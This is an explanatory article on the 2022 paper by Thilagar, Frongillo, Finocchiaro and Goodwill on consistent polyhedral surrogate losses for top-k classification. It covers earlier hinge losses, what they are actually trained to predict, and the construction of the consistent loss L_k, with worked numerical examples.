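# Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates for Top-k Classification: the 2022 Paper by Thilagar, Frongillo, Finocchiaro and Goodwill

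## Top-k classification and the hinge losses proposed for it, 2015 to 2020

In machine learning, a top-k classifier names k candidate labels for each input and succeeds if the true label is among them. *Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates for Top-k Classification and Variants* (2022), by Anish Thilagar, Rafael Frongillo, Jessie Finocchiaro and Emma Goodwill of the University of Colorado Boulder, is about the loss functions used to train such classifiers. The four worked out what three earlier convex, piecewise linear losses train a model to predict, which is not always the k most likely labels. They also built the first loss of this kind that does train a model to predict those labels. The proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) list Thilagar first, while the preprint lists the authors alphabetically.

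### The top-k loss and its substitutes

Suppose a search engine can show two of five candidate pages, and the user is looking for one of the five, with probabilities 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The top-k loss of a set S of k labels is 0 if the true label y is in S and 1 if it is not, so the expected loss is the probability that y is not in S. Showing the first two pages gives an expected loss of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, and any other pair does worse. In general, the best prediction is the k most likely labels, in any order, and the lowest achievable expected loss is 1 − σ_k(p), where p is the label distribution and σ_k(p) is the sum of its k largest probabilities.

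Training a model on this loss directly is impractical. The loss is always 0 or 1, so a small change to the model usually doesn't affect it, and an optimiser has no direction to follow. Researchers therefore train the model to minimise a surrogate loss L(u, y) that is easier to optimise, where u is the model's output, a vector of n real-valued scores, one per label. A link then turns the scores into a prediction. For top-k, the obvious link is to take the k highest scores and break ties by a fixed rule.

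Researchers usually want L to be convex, meaning that the loss at a point between two score vectors never exceeds the matching average of the losses at those two vectors. A convex function has no false bottoms: an optimiser that can go no lower has found the minimum. (That guarantee covers linear models but not deep networks, whose scores depend on their parameters in a more tangled way.)

But the minimum may still be the wrong place. A surrogate with its link is consistent if driving the surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the top-k loss to its minimum, given enough data and a rich enough model. Since a rich enough model can choose its scores separately for each input, it suffices to look at one label distribution at a time. The resulting condition is calibration. For every p, it requires

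inf { E L(u, Y) : the link sends u to a set that is not optimal for p } > inf { E L(u, Y) : any u }

where Y is drawn from p. In words, score vectors that lead to a wrong set must have an expected surrogate loss that stays a definite distance above the lowest one possible. Calibration and consistency are equivalent here, and most of the arguments below are about calibration because it is easier to check.

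Cross-entropy, the standard loss for neural-network classifiers (also known as the softmax loss), passes the test. Its formula is log Σ exp(u_j) − u_y, and its expected value is lowest when each exp(u_j) is proportional to p_j. Sorting the labels by score then sorts them by probability, which gives the correct top k for every k. But the model has to learn the entire label distribution, even though the search engine needs only the two most probable pages. Thilagar and colleagues show that most smooth losses behave this way because each score vector is optimal for at most one label distribution, so the optimal scores determine p.

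A hinge-like loss consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so the same score vector can be optimal for a whole region of distributions. In principle, the model need only learn which region the distribution is in. Thilagar and colleagues call it "conventional wisdom" that this makes learning more efficient. One proven advantage is that if a consistent loss is polyhedral (convex and piecewise linear), the top-k regret, meaning the loss above the lowest achievable, is at most a constant times the surrogate regret. Frongillo and Bo Waggoner proved this kind of linear bound in 2021, and most smooth losses do not have one.

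### The first top-k hinge losses

The hinge losses for top-k classification grew out of the multiclass support vector machine (SVM) that Crammer and Singer introduced in 2001. The multiclass hinge loss is 1 plus the highest score among the wrong labels minus the true label's score, or zero if that value is negative. It is zero only when the true label's score exceeds every other label's score by at least 1.

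That is a harsh demand when classes overlap. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2015), in *Top-k Multiclass SVM*, illustrated the problem with photographs from a scene-recognition dataset, in which a park, a river and a pond look much alike. Their starting point was a loss that lets k − 1 wrong labels outrank the true one for free:

ψ1(u, y) = (1 − u_y + (u∖y)_[k])_+

Here u∖y is the score vector with the true label's entry removed, and the subscript [k] denotes the k-th largest entry. The true label's score now has to exceed only the k-th largest score among the other labels.

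Unfortunately ψ1 is not convex once k is 2 or more, because the k-th largest entry of a vector is not a convex function of the vector. The second-largest entry of (1, 0) is 0, and so is that of (0, 1), yet halfway between them lies (0.5, 0.5), whose second-largest entry is 0.5. The sum of the k largest entries, on the other hand, is convex. Lapin and colleagues therefore replaced the k-th entry with an average of the top k:

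L2(u, y) = (1 − u_y + σ_k(u − e_y)/k)_+

The term u − e_y is the score vector with 1 subtracted from the true label's score, so that only the wrong labels get the benefit of the margin. They also derived a close relative from a family of ranking losses that Usunier, Buffoni and Gallinari had published in 2009:

L3(u, y) = (1/k) · Σ_{i=1..k} (1 − u_y + (u − e_y)_[i])_+

L2 averages the k comparisons and then cuts off the result at zero, so a large lead over one rival label can offset a loss to another. L3 cuts off each comparison at zero before averaging, which prevents this offsetting. L3 is therefore never smaller than L2, and both are upper bounds on ψ1. At k = 2 they are the same function. One of the comparisons is the true label with itself, which equals zero, so if the largest comparison is positive, the second largest cannot be negative. Both bounds are already in this article, though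 some later work, including the 2022 paper, credits them to the group's next one. The group's longer follow-up, *Analysis and Optimization of Loss Functions for Multiclass, Top-k, and Multilabel Classification* (2016), also records that they appeared here.

In tests on five image datasets, both versions gave better top-k accuracy than the ordinary multiclass SVM. Training with L2 at k = 10 raised top-5 accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on Caltech 101 Silhouettes, 1.2 on MIT Indoor 67 and 2.5 on SUN 397. The classifiers were linear and mostly used features from a pre-trained network. These tests don't show how the losses behave with unlimited data.

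A month later, Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2015) took up that question in *Loss Functions for Top-k Error*. They defined top-k calibration and proved that cross-entropy has it for every k and the multiclass hinge loss for none. The hinge loss fails at k = 1 because, if no label has probability of at least one half, the loss is lowest when all the scores are equal, and equal scores don't show which label is most likely. L2 and L3 reduce to this loss at k = 1, so the three researchers thought them unlikely to be calibrated, but they could "neither prove nor disprove" calibration for larger k.

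Lapin and colleagues did see a structural obstacle, which they traced to convexity. Suppose k = 2 and a single wrong label has an enormous score, with the true label in second place. The top-2 loss is 0, but the hinge losses and cross-entropy are large. A loss that applies weights to the sorted scores is convex if the weights never increase from the highest score down, so convex losses of this type must give the top scores at least as much weight as the rest, whereas a top-k loss should give them less. They gave up convexity and dropped the k − 1 highest scores from cross-entropy, which yields a calibrated loss. On a synthetic problem with three classes, it reached 96.1% top-2 accuracy, compared with 81.7% for plain cross-entropy.

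The advantage did not carry over to real data. Across 11 datasets, cross-entropy was competitive at every k, and the losses designed for a particular k brought small improvements at best. When Lapin and colleagues fine-tuned a whole network on ImageNet, cross-entropy reached 90.88% top-5 accuracy, against 90.77% for the best of the new losses. They recommended cross-entropy as the safe choice. One reason to keep looking for a better hinge loss is that calibration is a guarantee about models that can fit any function. Lapin and colleagues pointed out that linear classifiers cannot, so a loss aimed only at the top-k decision might still do better with them.

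### Yang and Koyejo's five losses

Forest Yang and Sanmi Koyejo settled the open cases in *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses* (2019), which appeared in its final form at ICML 2020. They compared five hinge-like losses, ψ1 to ψ5. Their ψ2 and ψ3 are L2 and L3, and the other two were new:

L4(u, y) = (1 − u_y + σ_k(u∖y)/k)_+

ψ5(u, y) = (1 − u_y + u_[k+1])_+

L4 (their ψ4) is the same as L2, except that it leaves the true label out of the average instead of including it with 1 subtracted from its score. It is also convex. ψ5 compares the true label's score with the (k+1)-th highest score among all labels. If the true label is in the top k, that score is the k-th highest among the other labels, so ψ5 equals ψ1. If the true label is outside the top k, ψ1 measures the gap up to the k-th highest score, while ψ5 measures the gap only up to the (k+1)-th. Like ψ1, ψ5 is not convex.

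A small example shows how much the five losses can differ. Let k = 3, give the true label a score of 0, and let the three highest-scoring other labels have scores 2, −2 and −3. The true label ranks second, so the top-3 loss is 0. ψ1 and ψ5 are also 0. L2 is 2/3. L3 is 1 because it counts the one label ahead in full. L4 is 0 because the two labels well behind exactly cancel the one ahead.

Of the five, only ψ5 is calibrated. Yang and Koyejo also confirmed that cross-entropy is calibrated, along with a wider class of smooth losses built from Bregman divergences (a family of distance-like measures that includes squared error).

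Their counterexample for the three convex losses has 11 labels and k = 2, and the problem occurs at the all-zero score vector. For example, suppose two labels have probability 0.32 each and the other nine have probability 0.04 each. The best prediction is clearly the two likely labels, which misses the correct label with probability 0.36.

Close to the zero vector, L2, L3 and L4 are the same function. Every comparison with a wrong label is near 1, well clear of the cut-off, so each loss is just 1 − u_y plus the average of the two highest wrong scores. At zero it equals 1 whichever label is true. Now raise the score of one of the likely labels by a small amount t:

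- With probability 0.32 that label is the true one, and the loss falls by t.
- With probability 0.68 it is a wrong label, it enters the average of two, and the loss rises by t/2.

The expected loss changes by 0.34t − 0.32t, an increase of 0.02t. Raising both likely labels increases it by 0.04t, and raising an unlikely one increases it far more. Every small change to the scores increases the expected loss, except adding the same constant to all of them, which has no effect. Because the losses are convex, the all-zero vector is therefore optimal, and the link has to choose two labels from an 11-way tie. If the tie-breaking rule favours two of the unlikely ones, the classifier misses with probability 0.92, and more data will not help. By the same arithmetic, zero is optimal for general k whenever no label has probability above 1/(k + 1), which is fairly common when there are hundreds of classes.

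ψ1 fails less badly. Yang and Koyejo showed that it is consistent when p_[k], the k-th largest probability, exceeds the total probability of all labels outside the top k. In the example p_[2] is 0.32 and the total outside is 0.36, so the condition just fails. Raising both likely labels by 1 gives an expected loss of 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, because a true label outside the top two then has a loss of 2. Raising only one of them gives 0 when that label is true and 1 otherwise, for an expected 0.68. The optimum thus gets one label right and leaves the second place to a tie among the other ten.

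ψ5 does not have this problem. Its loss is at least 1 unless the true label's score is strictly higher than the (k+1)-th highest score, and at most k labels can meet that condition. The expected loss is therefore at least the probability that the chosen set misses the true label, which here is at least 0.36. Raising the scores of the two likely labels by 1 gives an expected loss of exactly 0.36, and any score vector that links to a worse pair has a higher expected loss.

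Yang and Koyejo then trained models on a deliberately small problem, with 68 data points in 8 classes, and averaged the top-2 accuracy over 100 trials. The best possible accuracy was 0.294.

| Loss | Convex | Calibrated | Top-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ1 | no | no | 0.267 |
| L2 (ψ2) | yes | no | 0.252 |
| L3 (ψ3) | yes | no | 0.250 |
| L4 (ψ4) | yes | no | 0.247 |
| ψ5 | no | yes | 0.294 |

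Naming two of eight classes at random gives an expected accuracy of 0.25, so the model learned essentially nothing from the three convex losses. L2 and L3 are identical at k = 2, so the 0.002 difference between them is presumably noise. The experiment demonstrates the theory on a problem small enough to expose the flaw, but it is hard to infer from it how often the flaw matters on real images, where Lapin, Hein and Schiele had found that L2 and L3 helped. Yang and Koyejo's other argument for ψ5 is that, unlike cross-entropy, it remains consistent when restricted to linear functions, which bears on the earlier worry about linear classifiers.

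By 2020 there were three convex hinge-like losses, none of them calibrated, and a calibrated one, ψ5, that was not convex. Yang and Koyejo suspected that the two properties conflict for such losses. They considered a general form of hinge loss that compares the true label's score with a weighted sum of all the scores, sorted from highest to lowest, where the weight for each position is fixed. An average of the top k scores has weight 1/k in each of the first k positions. ψ5 has weight 1 in position k + 1 and 0 elsewhere, so it is not convex, because convexity requires that the weights never increase from one position to the next.

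For losses of this form the suspicion is well founded. Take weights that sum to 1 and never increase down the ranking, and start from a perfectly even label distribution. Raising the scores of any few labels by t raises the weighted sum by at least as much as it raises the true label's expected score, and by strictly more unless all the weights are equal. The zero vector is then the clear optimum, and it stays optimal if the distribution tilts very slightly towards k of the labels, although those k are now the right answer. (Equal weights escape this trap, but they produce a loss that only singles out the least likely label.)

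Yang and Koyejo conjectured that no convex, piecewise affine loss is top-k calibrated, whether or not it has this form. The 2022 paper refuted the conjecture.

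## What the inconsistent hinge losses are really trained to predict

If the scores that minimise L2, L3 or L4 for a label distribution don't identify the k most likely labels, they may still be the right answer to some other prediction problem. *An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2019) gave a general method for finding that problem, which Thilagar, Frongillo, Finocchiaro and Goodwill applied to top-k classification in 2022.

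### Embeddings

The method concerns discrete losses, which have a finite number of possible predictions. Top-k loss is one, since there are only finitely many sets of k labels. A surrogate L embeds a discrete loss ℓ if each prediction r has its own point φ(r) in score space such that:

- L(φ(r), y) = ℓ(r, y) for every label y
- for every label distribution, r minimises the expected value of ℓ exactly when φ(r) minimises the expected value of L

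(Not every prediction needs a point. It is enough to cover a collection that includes an optimal prediction for every distribution.)

The ordinary hinge loss is a simple case, where the label y is −1 or +1, the model produces a single score u, and the loss is (1 − yu)_+. At u = 1, the loss is 0 if the label is +1 and 2 if it is −1, and at u = −1 these values are swapped. At both scores, the loss is therefore twice the classification error. The score 1 is optimal exactly when the label +1 has probability at least one half, which is also when predicting +1 minimizes the expected classification error. So the hinge loss embeds twice the classification error.

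Finocchiaro and colleagues proved that every polyhedral loss embeds some discrete loss. For a given distribution, the expected loss is a weighted sum of convex, piecewise linear functions, so its graph consists of flat pieces, and its lowest points form a corner, an edge or a larger flat face. Changing the probabilities tilts the pieces but doesn't move the creases between them, as long as no probability becomes zero. There are only finitely many ways to choose which probabilities are zero, so those cases add finitely many more faces. Hence only finitely many sets of score vectors can be optimal, and a list with one vector from each set contains an optimal vector for every distribution. Restricting the surrogate to this list gives a discrete loss, which the original surrogate embeds.

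This determines what the link should do at the listed points, but training rarely ends exactly on one of them. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2024), in *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, illustrate the problem with the two-label hinge loss. Suppose the link predicts +1 only if u is at least 1. This link is correct at both embedded points, but if the label is certain to be +1, the scores 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 bring the loss toward zero while the prediction stays at −1.

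Their remedy is to make the link correct in a small neighbourhood of every optimal set. The construction starts by allowing every prediction at every point. Then, at every point within a distance ε of an optimal set, it rules out the predictions whose embedded points lie outside that set. If ε is small enough, at least one prediction remains at every point, and any choice among those remaining gives a calibrated link. The expected loss rises at or above some fixed rate as the scores move away from an optimal set. A score vector that links to a wrong prediction is at least ε away, so its expected loss exceeds the minimum by at least a fixed positive amount, as calibration requires.

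Every polyhedral loss is therefore consistent for the discrete loss it embeds, and the linear regret bound applies to that target too. That target may not be the one its designers intended. In 2018 Harish Ramaswamy and colleagues published a polyhedral loss for classifiers that may abstain, where abstaining is penalized half as much as a wrong answer. Abstaining corresponds to the all-zero score vector, which is optimal whenever no label has probability above one half. The same loss is inconsistent for ordinary classification, which doesn't allow abstention, because the all-zero vector can be optimal for two distributions with different most likely labels, and a link can map it to only one label.

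Finocchiaro and colleagues made this argument about L2 in their 2019 paper, for three labels and k = 2. The embedded points are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0) and their rearrangements. When the two less likely labels have about the same probability, (1, 0, 0) is optimal, but it doesn't show which of the two belongs in the top 2. So no link, including the usual one of taking the k highest scores, can make L2 consistent for top-k.

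### The target of L4

Thilagar and colleagues used the same reasoning to work out the targets of all three losses for any number of labels. The calculation is easiest for L4, which compares the true label's score with the average of the k highest wrong scores.

They first narrow down the scores. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change L4, so one can set the (k+1)-th highest score to zero. Raising all the negative scores to zero then never increases the loss, whichever label is true. This leaves a set T of at most k labels with positive scores. There is also no point in raising a score beyond the level at which its own label has zero loss, because a higher score only increases the loss for other labels. With scores capped at that level, the cut-off at zero never comes into play, and the loss is

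L4(u, y) = 1 − u_y + (1/k) · Σ_{i in T, i ≠ y} u_i

For a fixed T, this is linear in the scores. A linear function on a bounded region with flat sides reaches its minimum at a corner, so the embedding requires only a list of the corners. At a corner, every score is either zero or at its cap, and the caps make all the positive scores equal. If t is the number of labels in T and c is their common score, then c = 1 + (t − 1)c/k, which gives c = k/(k + 1 − t).

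At these points, the loss is 0 if the true label is in T and 1 + tc/k = (k + 1)/(k + 1 − t) otherwise. L4 therefore embeds a problem in which the prediction can be any set of up to k labels, and the loss for missing the true label increases with the size of the set. For k = 5, the loss for a miss is 1 with no labels in the set, then 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6 as the set grows to five labels.

Because of this rising cost, an extra label has to be likely enough to earn its place. Adding a label z to T lowers the expected cost if

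p_z > (probability of all labels outside T, including z) / (k + 1 − t)

For the last of the k places, the condition becomes p_[k] > 1 − σ_k(p), which means the k-th most likely label must be more likely than all the labels outside the top k put together. If it is, the labels ahead of it also meet their own conditions, and the optimal set is exactly the top k. Thilagar and colleagues conclude that L4 is consistent for top-k on these distributions. The condition is the same as the one for the non-convex ψ1 in *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses*, so convexity does not shrink the set of distributions covered by this condition.

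The region is fairly small, though. The k-th label can hold at most 1/k of the top k's total probability, so the condition requires that total to exceed k/(k + 1). The best possible classifier must therefore miss less than a third of the time for k = 2, and less than one time in eleven for k = 10. In the earlier search example with five pages and two places, the best two pages have a total probability of only 0.60. The expected loss is 1 for naming no page, 0.975 for naming the first, and 1.2 for naming the first two, so naming only the first is optimal.

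This also helps explain Yang and Koyejo's counterexample with 11 labels, two of which are likely. The expected loss is 1 for naming no labels, 1.02 for naming one of the likely labels and 1.08 for naming both. The all-zero scores mean naming no labels, so they are the correct answer to the problem L4 is trained on.

### The targets of L2 and L3

Applied to L2, the same procedure sorts the labels into three groups. Low labels have score 0, medium labels have score 1, and high labels share a higher score that depends on the size of the groups. With h high and m medium labels, at most k in total, the loss is:

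- 0 if the true label is high
- (h + m − 1)/(k − h) if it is medium
- (h + m − 1)/(k − h) + (k + 1)/k if it is low

For instance, when k = 3 and there are one high label and two medium labels, the losses are 0, 1 and 7/3. The i-th most likely label belongs in the high group if its probability exceeds (1 − σ_{i−1}(p))/(k − i + 1). For the most likely label, this threshold is 1/k.

The top k stand clear of the other labels when the high and medium groups together have k members. By the lemmas in the paper's appendix, this happens when

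p_[k] > k(1 − σ_h(p)) / ((k + 1)(k − h))

where h is the number of high labels. If there are none, the threshold is 1/(k + 1). This condition is stricter than the one for L4. The labels in places h + 1 to k are each at least as likely as the k-th, so it forces p_[k] to exceed k/(k − h) times the total probability outside the top k, whereas for L4 it need only exceed that total. Thus L4 finds the right labels wherever L2 does, and sometimes where L2 does not.

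L3 cuts off each comparison at zero separately, which allows more levels. The scores at its corners are whole numbers with no gaps between them, and at most k labels have a score above zero. A prediction is therefore a ranking with ties. Let q_i be the number of labels at level i. If the true label is at a level j above zero, the loss is

(1/k) · (q_j − 1 + Σ_{i>j} q_i(i − j + 1))

Each other label on the same level as the true label adds 1/k, and labels on higher levels add more the higher they are. If the true label is at level zero, the loss, calculated directly from the definition of L3, is 1 + (1/k) · Σ i·q_i. For example, with k = 3 and scores of 3, 2, 1 and then zeros, the loss is 0 if the true label is the first, 2/3 if it is the second, 5/3 if it is the third and 3 if it is any other. In 2020, Wang and Scott had used the embedding framework to find a similar target, also a ranking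 with ties, for another multiclass hinge loss.

### An example with four labels

Suppose there are four labels and k = 2, so that L2 and L3 are the same function. The table shows the expected losses at the corners for three distributions. It leaves out rearrangements that give a less likely label a higher score, since these are never better.

| Loss | Scores | p = (0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15) | p = (0.48, 0.30, 0.12, 0.10) | p = (0.45, 0.35, 0.12, 0.08) |
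|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, L3, L4 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2, L3, L4 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.825 |
| L4 | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| L2, L3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.025 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| L2, L3 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 1.125 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

For p = (0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15), all three losses have their lowest expected value at (1, 0, 0, 0). The loss there is 0 if label 1 is the true one and 1.5 otherwise, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. The most likely label has the highest score, but the other three tie for second. If the probabilities of labels 2 and 3 are swapped, the optimal scores are still (1, 0, 0, 0), but the correct prediction changes from labels 1 and 2 to labels 1 and 3. The link assigns only one set to this vector, so it is wrong for at least one of the two distributions. For example, a rule that breaks ties in favor of lower-numbered labels is right for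 the original distribution, but after the swap it misses the true label with probability 0.40, when 0.35 was possible.

The mistake is small here, but the losses fail even though label 1 is likely enough that the all-zero vector is no longer optimal. The problem therefore extends beyond the all-zero vector of Yang and Koyejo's counterexample.

With p = (0.48, 0.30, 0.12, 0.10), the second label is more likely than the last two together. L4 separates the top two labels from the rest, but L2 and L3 still produce a tie for second place. With p = (0.45, 0.35, 0.12, 0.08), all three losses give the right pair, L4 at (2, 2, 0, 0) and both L2 and L3 at (1, 1, 0, 0).

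Some of the formulas for L2 and L3 in the preprint of the 2022 paper are wrong. The condition for L2 lacks the factor k in the numerator, although the lemma behind it is stated correctly. For the first distribution in the table, the printed threshold is 1/6 and the correct one is 1/3. The second label's probability of 0.25 lies between them, so the printed condition wrongly excludes this case, where L2 does fail. The condition for L3 includes p_[k+1] > 1/(k + 1), which is impossible because the k + 1 most likely labels would then have a total probability above 1. The printed target for L3 also assigns a loss of 0 to the all-zero scores, where L3 equals 1. For k = 2, the corrected condition for L2 also applies to L3. These errors do not affect L_k, the consistent loss the paper constructs, because its derivation does not use these formulas.

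### Choosing to name fewer labels

Thilagar and colleagues suggest that the targets they uncovered may themselves be useful, since practical decisions rarely match a textbook loss. Their example is a search engine with ten slots on its first page. The usual link fills all ten. A link designed for L4's own target could return only seven results, and the search engine could leave the other three slots empty to reduce clutter or use them for advertisements. At the corresponding corner, the seven results each score 2.5 and all other pages score 0. An eighth result would be worth adding only if it had more than a quarter of the probability remaining after the first seven.

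However, the penalties in this problem come from the algebra of L4 and may not suit a search engine. The penalty for a miss is 2.75 with seven results and 11 with ten. A short list can also result from having little idea, although the paper says the loss encourages smaller sets only when one is sufficiently confident. If a hundred pages are equally likely, each has probability 0.01, well below the 1/11 required to name even one, so the optimal list is empty. For such a vague query, a search engine should presumably fill all ten slots.

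## The first consistent convex hinge-like loss for top-k

The embedding framework also lets one start from a discrete loss and build a polyhedral surrogate that embeds it. Finocchiaro and colleagues proved that one construction does this for every discrete loss. Top-k loss is discrete, so their theorem already contradicts Yang and Koyejo's conjecture. Thilagar and colleagues applied the construction to top-k loss, derived an explicit formula for the resulting surrogate, L_k, and proved that L_k is consistent for top-k loss when used with the usual link.

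### Building L_k

The recipe starts from the lowest achievable expected loss, known as the Bayes risk. For top-k, the Bayes risk at a label distribution q is 1 − σ_k(q). The surrogate is

L_k(u, y) = C(u) − u_y, where C(u) = max over all label distributions q of { Σ q_i u_i + 1 − σ_k(q) }

C is the convex conjugate of the negative of the Bayes risk. C(u) is the maximum, over all label distributions q, of the average score under q plus the unavoidable top-k loss. For a fixed q, this sum is linear in the scores, so C is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex.

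Two calculations show that L_k embeds top-k loss. If the true distribution is p, the expected value of L_k is C(u) − Σ p_i u_i. Since p is one of the distributions in the search, C(u) is at least Σ p_i u_i + 1 − σ_k(p). The expected value of L_k is therefore at least 1 − σ_k(p) for any scores u.

If the k labels in a set S each have a score of 1 and all others have a score of 0, the average score under q is the probability that q assigns to S, which never exceeds σ_k(q). So C(u) is at most 1, and it equals 1 when q puts all its probability on S. The loss is therefore 1 − u_y, which is 0 if the true label is in S and 1 if it is not, the same as top-k loss. Its expected value reaches the lower bound exactly when S is a correct top-k set.

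This definition of C involves infinitely many distributions, but n of them are enough. Sort the labels by score. Rearranging q so that higher-scoring labels have higher probabilities never lowers the average score and leaves σ_k(q) unchanged, so the search can skip every q that isn't in this order. Each remaining q is a mixture of n simple distributions, where the m-th one spreads its probability evenly over the m highest-scoring labels. Among ordered distributions, σ_k(q) is just the sum of the first k entries, so the whole expression is linear in q, and its maximum over mixtures occurs at one of the n ingredients. (Thilagar and colleagues reach the same result by a longer argument that shifts small amounts of probability between labels.)

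With an even spread over m labels, the average score is σ_m(u)/m. If m is at most k, then k guesses cover all m labels and the unavoidable loss is 0. Otherwise it is 1 − k/m. This gives

L_k(u, y) = max over m from 1 to n of { σ_m(u)/m + max(0, 1 − k/m) } − u_y

The first term is the average of the m highest scores. The second acts as a margin, which is zero up to m = k and then grows towards 1 − k/n. The last term reduces the loss as the true label's score rises. While the margin is zero, the average of the m highest scores is largest at m = 1, so only m = 1 matters among the first k values, which leaves n − k + 1 candidates in total.

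Computing them takes one sort and a running sum. Suppose there are four labels, k = 2, and the scores are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3. The running sums are 1, 1.8, 2.3 and 2.0. The candidates are 1 for m = 1, 2.3/3 + 1/3 = 1.1 for m = 3, and 2.0/4 + 1/2 = 1 for m = 4. The largest is 1.1, so the loss is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 or 1.4, depending on which label is correct. The largest candidate also determines the gradient. Here it comes from m = 3, so a training step pushes each of the three highest scores down with weight 1/3 and pushes the correct label's score up with weight 1.

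### The earlier example again

For p = (0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15) and k = 2, L2, L3 and L4 all have their lowest expected value at (1, 0, 0, 0), which doesn't show which label should rank second. The table gives the three candidates and the expected value of L_k at several score vectors.

| Scores | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 4 | Expected L_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
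| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 5/3 | 3/2 | 0.70 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |

The best pair of labels excludes the true label with probability 0.35, so no score vector can do better than (1, 1, 0, 0). If labels 2 and 3 swap probabilities, the minimum correctly moves to (1, 0, 1, 0).

Labels 1 and 2 have the same optimal score even though label 1 is much more likely. The model only has to learn which two labels belong in the set, whereas with cross-entropy it would also have to learn their order and probabilities.

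### Why the usual link works

The general theorem guarantees that a polyhedral loss has some calibrated link to the discrete loss it embeds, but not that the link is convenient. For example, the Lovász hinge, a polyhedral loss for making several yes-or-no predictions at once, embeds a problem in which the model may abstain on some of the predictions. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner report that simple threshold rules for deciding when to abstain are not always calibrated. Thilagar and colleagues therefore needed a separate proof that taking the k highest scores is a calibrated link for L_k.

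They first described every optimal score vector. Adding a constant to all the scores never changes L_k, so one can ignore such shifts. If the top k labels are unambiguous and every label has a positive probability, the only optimal vector has 1 for each of the top k labels and 0 for the rest. If several labels tie for the last places, each correct set of k labels gives an optimal vector of zeros and ones, and any weighted average of these vectors is also optimal. For p = (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and k = 2, the first label scores 1 and the other three share a total of 1, as in (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If a label has probability zero, lowering its score does not increase the expected loss.

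These vectors are the slopes of σ_k at p. By conjugacy, a score vector is optimal exactly when it is one of these slopes, with some extra freedom when probabilities are zero. Away from ties, σ_k adds up k fixed probabilities, so its slope is a vector of zeros and ones. At a tie, σ_k has a kink, and its slopes there also include everything between the slopes of the adjoining linear pieces.

The theorem says that if the link turns a score vector into a wrong set, that vector differs from every optimal one by at least 1/(2n) in some entry. A set of k labels can be wrong in two ways:

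- It contains a label less likely than the k-th most likely one. In an optimal vector, such a label scores at most 0, while the labels at least as likely as the k-th have scores that add up to k, with none above 1. Even if k − 1 of them score 1, a total of 1 remains for the others, so the k-th highest score is at least 1/n. For the unlikely label to catch up, at least one score has to move by half that distance.
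- It leaves out a label more likely than the k-th. In an optimal vector, this label scores exactly 1. Its rivals for the remaining places have a limited total to share, so at least one label in the wrong set scores no more than 1 − 1/k. Closing that gap requires moving some score by at least 1/(2k).

The proof in the preprint skips part of the second case. When the k-th largest probability is positive, it assumes that every wrong set contains a label less likely than the k-th most likely label. With p = (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and k = 2, the set of labels 2 and 3 is wrong, yet neither label is less likely than the second most likely one. The argument above covers this case, so the theorem still holds.

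Because L_k is polyhedral, a fixed minimum distance like this is enough for calibration. The argument works for any way of breaking ties, so L_k also satisfies the definition in *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses*, which requires a correct prediction under every tie-breaking rule.

The distance 1/(2n) reflects the worst case, with many labels tied. If all the probabilities are positive and different, the optimal scores are 1 and 0, and some score has to move by at least 1/2 before the prediction is wrong. But a regret bound has to cover the worst case, and in Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner's version the constant is inversely proportional to the worst-case distance. With 1,000 labels the proven distance is only 1/2,000, so the guarantee on top-k regret may be quite loose.

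### How L_k gets around the argument for the conjecture

The argument for the conjecture relied on convex hinge losses that apply one fixed list of weights to the sorted scores. Unless the weights are all equal, such a loss can reach its minimum at the zero vector even when only one set of k labels is correct.

L_k is a maximum over several lists of weights, each with its own margin. The m-th list assigns weight 1/m to each of the m highest scores and 0 to the rest. The weights in each list never increase from the highest score to the lowest, so each list defines a convex function, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

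Near the zero vector, the m = n term is the largest because it has the largest margin, and its weights are all equal. If one label's score rises by a small amount t, C rises by t/n, while the expected score of the true label rises by t times that label's probability. So raising the score of any label with probability above 1/n reduces the expected loss. The zero vector is therefore optimal only if all labels are equally likely, in which case every set of k labels is correct.

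The other lists then keep the scores from growing too large. In the four-label example, if the scores of labels 1 and 2 rise together from 0 to t, the expected loss is 0.5 − 0.15t until t reaches 1, where all three candidates are equal. After that, the highest score is the largest candidate, and the expected loss increases as 0.35t. A single list of weights cannot produce both effects, so the argument for the conjecture doesn't apply to L_k.

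### Earlier losses of the same kind

For k = 1, top-k loss is ordinary classification error, and the formula becomes

L_1(u, y) = max over m from 1 to n of { (σ_m(u) + m − 1)/m } − u_y

Fathony, Liu and colleagues had already defined this loss in *Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2016), as the maximum of (Σ_{i in S} u_i + |S| − 1)/|S| over all non-empty sets S of labels, minus u_y. For a given size m, the best set consists of the m highest-scoring labels, so the two formulas are identical. The optimal scores also agree. Fathony and colleagues require the scores to sum to zero and find that the most likely label scores (n − 1)/n and every other label −1/n, which is (1, 0, …, 0) shifted by a constant. They also proved that the loss is consistent for ordinary classification. In 2024, Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner described the case k = 1 as "what appears to be a novel surrogate",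 although they cited the 2016 paper elsewhere for a similar construction.

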